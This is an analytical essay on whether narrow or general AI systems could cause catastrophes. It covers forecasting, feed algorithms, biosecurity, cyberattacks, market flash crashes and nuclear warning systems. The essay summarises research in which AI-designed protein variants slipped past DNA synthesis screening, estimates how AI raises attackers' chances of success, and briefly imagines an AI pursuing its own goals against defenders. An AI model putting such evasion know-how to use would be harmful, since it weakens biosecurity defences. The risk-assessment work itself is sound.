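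The 2026 Atlantic season was unusually quiet, with ten named storms and only one hurricane, according to NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026). That hurricane, Isaias, hit Florida in October. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports a preliminary analysis by the company HurriLab, which found that Google DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours three days ahead. The main physics-based models predicted landfall at least 24 hours too late and too far west. One storm is weak evidence, but the AI model was also more accurate in the Pacific, which had a record number of storms in 2026.

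*AIFS-TC* (2026) notes that most AI models predict the tracks of tropical cyclones well but underestimate their intensity. Google DeepMind trained its model specifically for these storms. Even within weather forecasting, a more specialised system did better than broader ones. The European weather centre has since developed a simple correction for its general weather model. Lowry reports that, in tests on the 2025 season, the correction cut the error in intensity to about a third of its previous size.

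Human forecasters still issue the official hurricane forecast. The National Weather Service says this forecast is more skilful and consistent than any single model, but its own results for 2025 show Google DeepMind's model ahead on many track forecasts. The claim about consistency is stronger, because models can change their predictions sharply every six or twelve hours. Google DeepMind's model did this at first for Hurricane Lowell in 2026, even though its track errors were much smaller than those of the official forecast. Forecasters give up some accuracy to avoid such jumps, because officials cannot order an evacuation in the morning and cancel it in the afternoon.

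A better forecast also helps only as far as people can act on it. After a warning, people can take shelter, but they don't have time to rebuild their roofs to withstand a category 5 hurricane. Four days before Hurricane Melissa reached Jamaica in October 2025, the center's forecast of its track was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 kilometres), according to slides from NOAA. The storm still did damage that the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank put at $8.8 billion, or 41% of the country's annual output.

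### Recommendation algorithms

Recommendation algorithms reach far more people than either of the other technologies. Over 3.5 billion people use Facebook, Instagram or another of Meta's apps every day, and YouTube said in 2018 that recommendations accounted for 70% of viewing time. A typical system first picks hundreds of posts or videos that might interest a user. It then predicts how likely the user is to watch, like, share or comment on each one, combines these predictions into a score and shows the highest-scoring items first.

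Many people suspect that ranking feeds by algorithm makes politics more hostile, since anger attracts attention. Academics and Meta tested this in large experiments around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users got a feed with the newest posts first for three months. They spent much less time on the apps. On Facebook they saw 15% more political content and 69% more content from untrustworthy sources, but about half as much uncivil content. Their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility to the other party did not measurably change.

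Two related experiments had similar results. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (2023), Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed 23,377 users about a third less content from people and pages that shared their politics. This had no measurable effect on eight kinds of attitude. In the other experiment, removing reshared posts made people less informed about the news but did not make them less polarised.

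These null results are good evidence that changing one adult's feed for three months has at most a small effect on political attitudes. They are much weaker evidence about a society where everyone has used such feeds for fifteen years. A participant's friends, local politicians and newspapers still used the ordinary algorithm, and any effect it had on them also reached the participant. The ordinary algorithm was also unusual at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election that reduced misinformation in the ordinary feed, which would make the algorithm look better in the comparison.

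Later experiments did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues recruited 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US election campaign. A browser extension used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes, and moved those posts up or down the feed. After ten days, people who saw fewer of them felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more felt about two points colder. Americans' feelings towards the other party had changed by about that much in three years. The experiment was too short to show whether the effect lasts. It tested what a different ranking could do, not the effect of X's own algorithm.

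In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues assigned almost 5,000 Americans to either X's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching to the algorithm made some political opinions more conservative among people used to the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off for people used to it had no comparable effect, probably because it had already led them to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still saw in the chronological feed. This could help explain the null results from 2020, because those experiments also turned off an algorithm that people had used for years. Neither switch affected hostility between the parties.

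Social media algorithms clearly make people spend more time on the apps. They also have political effects in some cases, but the ones researchers have measured are modest. Their total effect remains unknown because researchers can't compare a society that has them with an otherwise identical one that doesn't.

### Do later steps always set the pace?

*AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combines a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain with data on 15 million uses of Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialised AI models. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. For someone who works 45 hours a week, that is equivalent to about 18% more working time. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while 25% said it had shrunk. As analysis becomes faster, physical experiments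 and checking take up more of the research process.

The survey relies on scientists' own estimates of time saved, which are often unreliable, and many of its authors work for Google. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026), a study from OpenAI, which also sells AI to scientists, gives a similar picture of where AI helps. It found that reading and writing account for over half of the average scientist's research messages to ChatGPT. Neither task was likely to be the bottleneck in a drug trial.

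Codreanu and colleagues also found that scientists use general-purpose models for coding, writing and general analysis, and specialised models for predictions and simulations in their own fields. Each kind makes the other more useful, so a specialised model's effect now depends partly on the general-purpose models available.

AI may increase individual scientists' output more than it speeds up science as a whole. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who use AI publish about three times as many papers, but that AI-assisted research covers a range of topics about 5% narrower. Successful scientists may be more likely to use AI, which would explain some of the difference in output. The narrowing makes sense because AI works best where there is already plenty of data, as there was for protein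 structures.

Drug development fits the pattern of fast early steps and slow later ones very well. Hurricane forecasting fits it less well, because forecasters can check every forecast against the weather within days. They could therefore come to trust a new model in one season, and its benefits are limited by how well people can prepare. Recommendation algorithms do not fit the pattern at all, because no laboratory or regulator has to approve a ranking before it reaches a user, and the company can test it within seconds from the user's clicks. Specialised AI therefore spreads fastest where its results are quick to check and it can act on them directly. But quick tests cover only what the company has chosen to measure, such as whether a change keeps people watching. The company may never find out how the same change affects politics.

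### How much of a transformation is this?

The lowest of Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three grades requires practically irreversible change in one domain. AlphaFold meets this standard in structural biology, where researchers now routinely start from a predicted structure, but not in medicine. The hurricane model probably falls short, because it greatly improved a service that was already improving, and forecasters could return to the physics-based models that weather agencies still run. Recommendation algorithms are the strongest candidate, because they changed how billions of people find news and entertainment, and no single company could give them up without losing users to its competitors. None of the three comes near the middle grade, which is for technologies comparable to electricity.

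Even a narrow change can matter if it affects what comes next. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues in *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) that several transformations may arrive before AGI and change who has power, what tools people have and how they think about AI. The paper describes three possible sequences. In the first, AI has modest effects until a sudden intelligence explosion. In the second, it starts by speeding up the economy and research in general. In the third, it starts by changing how people find information, make decisions and coordinate, which could leave them either much better prepared for AGI or badly misled.

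Forethought thinks people pay too much attention to the first sequence. Technologies rarely advance in large jumps, so systems somewhat weaker than AGI should be able to change a great deal. People can also do more about early changes, because those are easier to predict and because later generations, with more AI to help them, can work on later changes. The main objection is that AGI may arrive too soon for other technologies to spread first. Forethought is more confident that the order matters than it is about what the order will be.

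Of the three cases, recommendation algorithms are the best test of this argument, since they already influence what people see and believe. Forethought itself puts social media among the technologies that change how people interact without much changing the balance of power in the world, and the experiments give little reason to disagree. But the algorithms also helped bring about more general AI by supplying money and hardware. The advertising they support pays for much of the AI research at Google and Meta. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in 2024 that the company had ordered far more AI chips than it needed at the time because it had fallen behind in recommending short videos, and those chips later helped it train language models.

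That supports Forethought's claim that early uses of AI can shape later ones, but not its stronger suggestion that a full transformation will come before AGI. AlphaFold and the hurricane model are weak evidence on that point, because broad models would produce most of the early changes Forethought has in mind, such as AI that helps people make decisions or takes on ever larger tasks. Evidence from 2026 also partly fits the first sequence. METR found that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic, while the productivity statistics still showed no AI boom.

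## Could a system that is strong in one field cause a catastrophe?

AlphaFold sped up one step in drug development, but patients gain little until the slower steps speed up too. Harm may not require progress at every step because, as Jones argues, breaking one weak link can be enough to cause it.

The idea goes back to the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 O-ring theory, named after the rubber seals on the space shuttle Challenger. Conversable Economist recounts that cold weather in 1986 made the seals brittle, so they leaked and the shuttle exploded. Better engines could not have made up for the bad seals. For the same reason, an AI that could only break into computers would add little to economic growth, but it might do great damage to a financial system.

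The size of the damage depends on whether anything can replace the broken link. Hospitals have emergency generators, banks keep copies of their records, and engineers repair what fails. The economic model of weak links assumes there are no substitutes, so it probably overstates the harm from a short breakdown. It fits better where the damage is permanent or spreads by itself, as a virus does.

### Attackers have weak links too

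A serious attack takes many steps, and failure at one can ruin it. The Japanese doomsday cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money but tried and failed to make two kinds of biological weapon, according to *AI and Cheap Weapons*. Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, attributes this partly to gaps in knowledge and trouble in the laboratory, even though the cult's lead scientist had a PhD in virology. The Soviet and Iraqi governments had far greater resources but struggled to coordinate large teams in secret.

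AI helps a group seeking a weapon most when knowledge is what the group lacks. *AI and Cheap Weapons* points out that even with free expert advice, a group that wanted a nuclear weapon would have to pay for uranium enrichment and large-scale manufacturing. A biological laboratory costs much less.

A calculation shows how different kinds of AI would help different attackers. Suppose an attack has six independent steps, all of which must succeed. An expert team has a 90% chance at five of the steps but only a 10% chance at the sixth. A novice has a 30% chance at each. A specialised tool raises the chance at the sixth step to 90%, while a general assistant raises the chance to 60% at any step where it was lower. The table shows the chance that the whole attack succeeds.

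| | No AI | Specialised tool | General assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert team | 6% | 53% | 35% |
| Novice | 0.07% | 0.2% | 5% |

The specialised tool makes the expert team nine times as likely to succeed but leaves the novice with almost no chance. The general assistant makes the novice 64 times as likely to succeed. If a hundred novices tried, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 7% without AI and 99% with the assistant. These numbers are illustrative, and real attempts would not be independent, since many would fail for the same reason. Still, a narrow system can be dangerous if its users already have the other skills they need.

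### Design tools and chatbots in biology

Sandbrink drew a similar distinction between two kinds of AI that could contribute to biological weapons, biological design tools and chatbots. Biological design tools learn from biological data and propose new proteins. They would mainly help experts, and could make worse weapons possible. Chatbots would mainly help people with less training do what experts can already do. They can explain a subject at the user's level, bring up problems the user didn't know to ask about, and suggest why an experiment failed. Together, the two could enable more people to make worse weapons. Sandbrink called most of these risks speculative in 2023, when design tools could produce only proteins with fairly simple functions.

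Better design might also make biological weapons more attractive to governments. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but left them out of its war plans because they had a short shelf life and might have harmed its own troops. Governments would have less reason for such restraint if the weapons were more predictable.

Sandbrink recounts that in 2022, Urbina and colleagues showed that an AI tool for discovering drugs could also design new toxic chemicals that might plausibly serve as weapons. They did not make any of the chemicals. So a narrow system can supply a dangerous design, but an attacker would still have to turn it into a working weapon. Chemicals also do not spread from person to person, which limits the harm one attack can do.

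Building a biological design usually requires DNA, and many companies that make DNA to order screen requests for anything dangerous. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders* (Wittmann et al.) calls DNA production a "key choke point" because it turns digital designs into physical material. Defenders can use this step to stop an attacker who already has a dangerous design.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, the same team (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) tested these checks against variants of known dangerous proteins, which they designed with openly available AI. According to heise online's *Potentially dangerous AI-generated proteins are not always recognised*, they ran more than 75,000 variants through four commercial screening systems, and thousands passed undetected. The researchers then worked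 with the industry to update the software, and GlobalSpec reports that it caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences in a second trial.

The study is good evidence that a specialised tool can weaken one of the defences against biological weapons, and that defenders can repair much of the damage if they find the problem first. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because the proteins were computer predictions and nobody knows how many would have worked. The repair is also limited because the software looks for proteins related to known threats. In a comment published by the Science Media Centre, an expert called predicting entirely new ones a significant future challenge.

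### Can a chatbot replace laboratory experience?

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of chatbots with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks, they used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All could search the internet, and half could also use the leading AI models of mid-2025 with their safety filters off. Nobody taught the participants the techniques or told them what materials to use.

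| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference was statistically significant. But for 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the stage. When they combined all the tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that people with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6 times. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is a better way to learn what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Over time, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

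The trial makes it unlikely that the chatbots of mid-2025 could turn most novices into competent virologists in two months, but it could easily have missed a smaller effect. Hong and colleagues had expected completion rates of 40% with AI and 19% without it, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real project harder. It cannot show how much AI helps experts, or what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do for novices.

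### Where the laboratories stood in late 2026

Anthropic has studied how Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, affects experts' work. Teams used the model for a research exercise on viruses that infect bacteria, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results. Thirteen of the 16 participants said they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would take 15 working days to reproduce without it. For work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5, the estimate was 8.4 days. But no report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at reviewing research and analysing data, but often misjudged how new an idea was or which technical details mattered.

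Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not reached its higher threshold for biological and chemical risk. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains that this threshold concerns whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of the extremely specialised expertise needed for a novel weapon. Anthropic already treated Opus 5.5 as having reached a lower threshold, which covers help with known types of weapon. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision on Mythos 5.2 but doubts that the tests behind it would catch a sudden improvement in advance. He also wants Anthropic to say what result would have crossed the threshold.

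Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. FOX Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes five of the cases, in which researchers used Claude for work that could have helped develop biological weapons. Such work can also have legitimate purposes, so the cases do not prove that anyone was building a weapon. But they do not fit well into the contrast between chatbots for novices and design tools for experts, because they involved trained people using a general-purpose model.

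Sandbrink expected the two kinds of AI to converge, and by late 2026 this had partly happened. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 85% on a test of designing proteins that bind to a target. General models can also produce specialised ones. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5* reports that Mythos 5, with only high-level human guidance, trained a model that outperformed one 100 times its size, recently published in *Science*.

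Design tools may still be harder to control. A company can block users of a model that runs on its own computers, but developers often let anyone download design tools. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 biological AI tools in 76 countries. Researchers released almost as many in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Most are probably harmless, but no single company or government can decide who uses them.

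### The strongest hacker was a general-purpose model

In cybersecurity, the clearest jump in dangerous ability came from a broad model. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and, through a programme called Project Glasswing, gave it to selected organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* describes it as a general-purpose language model that found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a striking rise in scores on many other tests too.

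Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence and treated finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate abilities, both of which an attacker needs. It combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure exploitation, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two or three months ahead.

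The improvement in finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded by 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May, but Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so people were searching much harder. The startup AISLE reported that even some small, openly available models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a heavily checked program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

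Claude Mythos Preview did best at tasks that combine several skills. Companies that tested it said it could combine several minor weaknesses into a serious one. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by the British government's AI Security Institute, found continued improvement on separate hacking challenges and significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. Mythos Preview completed one of the simulated attacks from start to finish in three of ten attempts, which no other model had done.

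### More flaws, but a stable share exploited

Since then, people have recorded software flaws much faster. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 for 2026 by 13 November. CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 by the next morning, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck thinks AI accounts for most of the increase, although it credits Anthropic with only 442 of the flaws. The share that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4%.

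Attacks increase as the number of flaws grows, even if the share that attackers exploit stays the same. At 1.4%, they would exploit about 670 flaws for 2025 and 1,400 for 2026 so far. Google's narrower count has also risen. *Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026) reports that Google found 127 exploited flaws in all of 2025 and 141 in the first eight months of 2026, so the monthly average rose by about two thirds. Google's researchers attribute the rise mainly to attackers more quickly exploiting dangerous flaws that are already public, rather than to a flood of newly discovered ones.

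These counts are a poor guide to the risk of a catastrophe, because one flaw in a program that everyone uses can matter more than thousands of others. Once a flaw is recorded, somebody can also repair it. In July, *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people find flaws more than it was helping attackers use them. The figures fit the idea that attackers have weak links too. Flaws have become much easier to find, but attackers still need the time, skill and motive to use them.

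That could change as more people get access to strong models. *A Mythos moment?* (Pérez-Cruz), a Bank for International Settlements paper, concludes that AI strengthens both attack and defence but that the costs may favour attackers. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a June 2026 warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. Uren takes this to mean that the agencies no longer believe anyone can keep powerful hacking AI out of the wrong hands.

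### Does danger come from skill or from breadth?

Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* argues that an AI skilled in only one field could cause a catastrophe. A malicious expert needs only an AI that is good at biology, not one that can also write poetry or run a company. The article compares a system that is superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre elsewhere to a toddler with a gun. Because AI progress is uneven, it predicts that the first society-wide harms will come from systems like this.

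A sceptic can reply that, unlike a gun, a protein design or a software flaw is only one part of a working weapon. Aum Shinrikyo had an expert and still failed. Most of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial also failed, although they had equipment, materials and AI models that could answer questions about every step. On this view, AI becomes dangerous when it can connect the steps of an attack and notice and recover from its own mistakes, which requires broad ability.

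Both sides can be right about different attackers. If a skilled team lacks only a good design, a specialised tool could be decisive, because the team already has the other skills it needs. Someone with few skills needs an AI that supplies most of the expertise. In biology, such an AI would also have to guide the user through the physical work or control laboratory equipment. In cybersecurity, nearly all the work happens on computers, so a general model can do many of the steps itself. This may explain why broad AI has made more visible progress in hacking than in helping novices with laboratory work.

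A system can have broad skills within a field without being generally intelligent. A complete hacking system would need to program, plan and understand networks, but it wouldn't need to know medicine. A company could in principle build one that was useless for anything else, but the strongest systems have gained dangerous skills along with many others. The table shows scores Anthropic published for two versions of the same model. The hacking and protein design scores are for Mythos, which has looser safeguards, and the rest are for Fable, which is available to everyone.

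| Test | Version 5.1 (September 2026) | Version 5.2 (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated cyberattacks (CyScenarioBench) | 61.7% | 76.3% |
| Protein design | 79.1% | 85.1% |
| Software engineering (FrontierSWE) | 56.3% | 69.9% |
| Business workflows | 31.4% | 51.4% |
| Remote freelance work (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% |

The last row supports Transformer's argument about uneven systems. A model that did well in most of the simulated cyberattacks still scored below 50% on ordinary freelance work. Although it is a poor example of a system strong in only one field, it shows that a machine can gain dangerous skills before it can do everything people can.

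### Mass harm and extinction

A specialised system could plausibly help cause a catastrophe that kills ten million people or more. The most likely route is a biological design tool used by a government programme or an unusually skilled group that already has a laboratory. People can do the parts that the tool cannot, so this route does not require general intelligence. No published evidence shows that today's tools are good enough for this, and the designs in the best-known studies never became weapons. Few people have both the skills and the motive, which keeps the risk low at any given time. Models with broad but uneven abilities could raise the risk by giving more people the missing skills.

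Hacking alone is less likely to kill so many people. It could cause enormous economic damage, but power companies and banks can usually restore their systems. Ten million deaths would probably require long failures of electricity, water or food supplies in many places at once. An attack on a virology laboratory, the other target Jones mentions, could be worse if it led to the release of a dangerous virus. If the attackers only stole data, they would still have to do the biological work.

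Extinction is much harder to cause. Sandbrink thinks design tools might one day help create pathogens that threaten humanity's existence. Natural pathogens may face a trade-off between spreading easily and killing their hosts, and deliberate design might overcome it. But such a pathogen would also have to reach people on remote islands and in isolated communities, despite quarantines, vaccines and treatments. Specialised AI helps defenders too. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers used protein models to predict how the virus might escape immunity and to speed up work on vaccines.

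Extinction is even less likely because a government gains nothing from a weapon that kills its own population, and very few groups want to kill everyone. One specialised tool is therefore very unlikely to cause human extinction, although nobody can rule it out. A determined group with much broader AI, or an AI acting on its own goals, would be more dangerous if it could keep adapting as people defended themselves.

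## Can many limited systems together cause a catastrophe?

Many limited systems might do great harm together even if none is powerful and nobody wants the result. Three incidents from finance and nuclear warning systems show how small automated errors can spread. The software was very simple by today's standards, but it acted faster than people could work out what was happening.

### Three failures of simple automation

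On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, jointly investigated this "flash crash". The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists their findings, which focus on E-Minis, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 share index.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | An investment company starts a program to sell 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion |
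| 2:41–2:44 | High-speed traders who bought many of the contracts start to resell them, and the price falls by 3% |
| 2:45:13–2:45:27 | These traders trade 27,000 contracts but add only about 200 to their holdings, and the price falls by another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers pause trading for five seconds |
| About 3:00 | Most shares are back near their earlier prices |

The program sold contracts at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. As high-speed traders traded the contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. It finished in 20 minutes, although an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours. If each contract it sold had led to ten more trades, each sale would have added eleven trades to the volume, and the program would then have sold 9% of eleven, or about one more contract. With more reselling than that,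 the program would have kept speeding up even without any other trading.

According to the exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), the five-second pause gave buyers time to enter and change orders, which led to the recovery. CME also objected that the large sale was only 1.3% of the day's volume. In the statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

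A more intelligent selling program would have slowed down as the price fell. But making every trading system more intelligent might not have prevented the crash. Many firms' systems stopped trading when prices moved strangely, which protected each firm but left the market with even fewer buyers. A simple rule that applied to everyone did more good than these separate safeguards.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost over $460 million in 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened:

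- Knight installed new software on the servers that sent its orders to the market, but a technician missed one of the eight. That server still had a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003.
- The new software used a setting that had once switched on the old program. When customers' orders arrived with this setting, the eighth server ran the old program.
- The old program divided large orders into small ones. In 2005 Knight had moved the function that told it when an order was complete, and had not tested it again. It therefore kept sending orders without end.
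- The company's computers sent staff 97 emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them.
- While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly. Those servers then started running the old program too.

Knight had received 212 customer orders and made four million trades before it stopped. The account that held the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop the orders. More intelligence might have helped, since a person or an AI that understood the emails could have found the fault before trading began, but it was not necessary. A second technician could have noticed the missed server, and a basic check could have compared the orders going out with those coming in.

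In the third incident, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite appeared to detect the launch of five American nuclear missiles. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think it probably detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a US missile base. Software classified the signals as an attack and sent an alarm up the chain of command. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge of the satellite centre, reported a false alarm. The visual images did not confirm a launch, the warning system was new and unreliable, and he did not think anyone would start a nuclear war with five missiles.

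Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, thinks the false alarm that Petrov handled was extremely unlikely to lead to catastrophe, although popular accounts say he prevented a nuclear war. Podvig, Forden and Postol had earlier called the incident "all but disastrous". Other command centres also had to assess the alarm. Even if those centres had accepted it as real, Soviet leaders could at most have issued a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering one. The procedure was then to wait for confirmation, normally nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.

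A better image classifier might have recognised the reflections. But Petrov's argument about the five missiles relied on knowledge of how wars start, which a system trained only to detect launches would lack. A system with broader intelligence would therefore have been useful in 1983, provided it advised people and could not launch anything itself.

### Structural risk

The SEC could blame Knight for poor procedures, but nobody was clearly to blame for the flash crash. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, makes a similar distinction in a comment on *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*. He says people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing, whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong.

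The term "structural risk" comes from *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), which argues that the usual division of AI risks into misuse and accidents covers only the last step before the harm. A structural risk comes from how technology changes the situation in which people make decisions. The paper's example is the railways of 1914, which worked as intended and which no one misused. Interlocking timetables meant that European governments had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, and some historians think this helped turn a crisis into a world war.

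Structure also affects technology. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Its sensors had detected her early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched it off because they feared that frequent braking would make the car look worse than its competitors. They were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of closing the project, and a better vision system would not have removed that pressure.

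*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* notes that the category of structural risks has vague boundaries, because nearly every accident has some structural causes. The category is most useful for finding cases where replacing one careless person would barely reduce the danger. Such cases do not depend on how general the technology is.

### Military AI and nuclear weapons

Military competition creates strong pressure to let machines make decisions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and gained an advantage by "operating at machine speed". If every government reasons this way, fear that a rival will automate can be enough to make both sides do it.

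In Ukraine, part of the pressure comes from jamming, which cuts the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Some drones therefore carry software that keeps steering towards a target after the pilot has selected it. Bondar (2025), in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, reported that this raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. Following a moving object is a narrow skill, so such weapons can spread without AGI.

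Human approval may be a weak safeguard if people have to keep up with a machine. In 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. Israel's military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, a fairly simple classifier greatly increased the number of people the army could attack, while the checks on each decision became weaker.

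Fast automated forces could also turn a border incident into a war before leaders understood what had happened, much as trading programs turned a large sale into a crash. An exchange could pause all traders at once, but no authority can do the same for rival armies, and a government that paused only its own systems might lose the battle.

Nuclear war is the most plausible way for such a failure to kill tens of millions of people. AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling any weapon. Nuclear deterrence relies on each side keeping enough weapons to retaliate after an attack. Zwetsloot and Dafoe describe the fear that AI could analyse sensor data well enough to find hidden submarines and mobile missiles. A country that expected to lose its weapons might use them first in a crisis, even if it only wanted to defend itself.

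Finding nearly all of a country's mobile launchers would be very hard. According to Podvig, Soviet planners expected only about 15% of theirs to survive an American attack, but thought these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. If AI had helped find nine in ten of those survivors, the rest could still have destroyed about eight targets. A specialised tracking system therefore seems unlikely to make a first strike safe for the attacker. Fear of such a system could still be dangerous, because governments keep both their tracking abilities and their weaknesses secret.

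AI might also make warning systems more accurate, but the poor quality of these systems has sometimes protected people. Podvig found that Soviet operators expected false alarms and distrusted warnings. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent about thirty missile command centres an order to go on alert, and only one obeyed. If identical software had run all thirty, they would probably have made the same decision, whether it was right or wrong.

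Suppose that a warning system produces ten false alarms a year and leaders have a one in 10,000 chance of acting on each. The yearly risk of a mistaken launch is then about one in 1,000. If AI cuts the false alarms to one a year, but leaders trust the system more and have a one in 500 chance of acting on that alarm, the yearly risk doubles to one in 500. These numbers are invented, but they show why accuracy alone does not make a warning system safe.

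The time available for a decision also matters. The Arms Control Association describes a false alarm in 1979, when software simulating a Soviet attack somehow fed into the live American warning system. Zbigniew Brzezinski, the president's national security adviser, heard that 2,200 missiles were on their way. He was a minute from calling the president to recommend retaliation when he learned the alarm was false.

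The Soviet plan to wait for explosions allowed more time to discover mistakes. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed it to use nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data that missiles are on their way, though Podvig thinks the country's basic procedures are probably unchanged. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement would rule out an automatic launch, but not an AI warning of an attack that leaves leaders minutes to respond.

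### Slow routes to catastrophe

A few writers think that AI could cause an existential catastrophe gradually. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, make the argument that assumes the least about AI. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or makes people less able to respond, without being one itself. A war between great powers is the standard example because it might lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop worse ones. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that AI can be a risk factor by changing who has power and what information people can trust. For instance, the belief that the United States and China are in an AI race could make them less willing to cooperate on other dangers, even if the belief is false.

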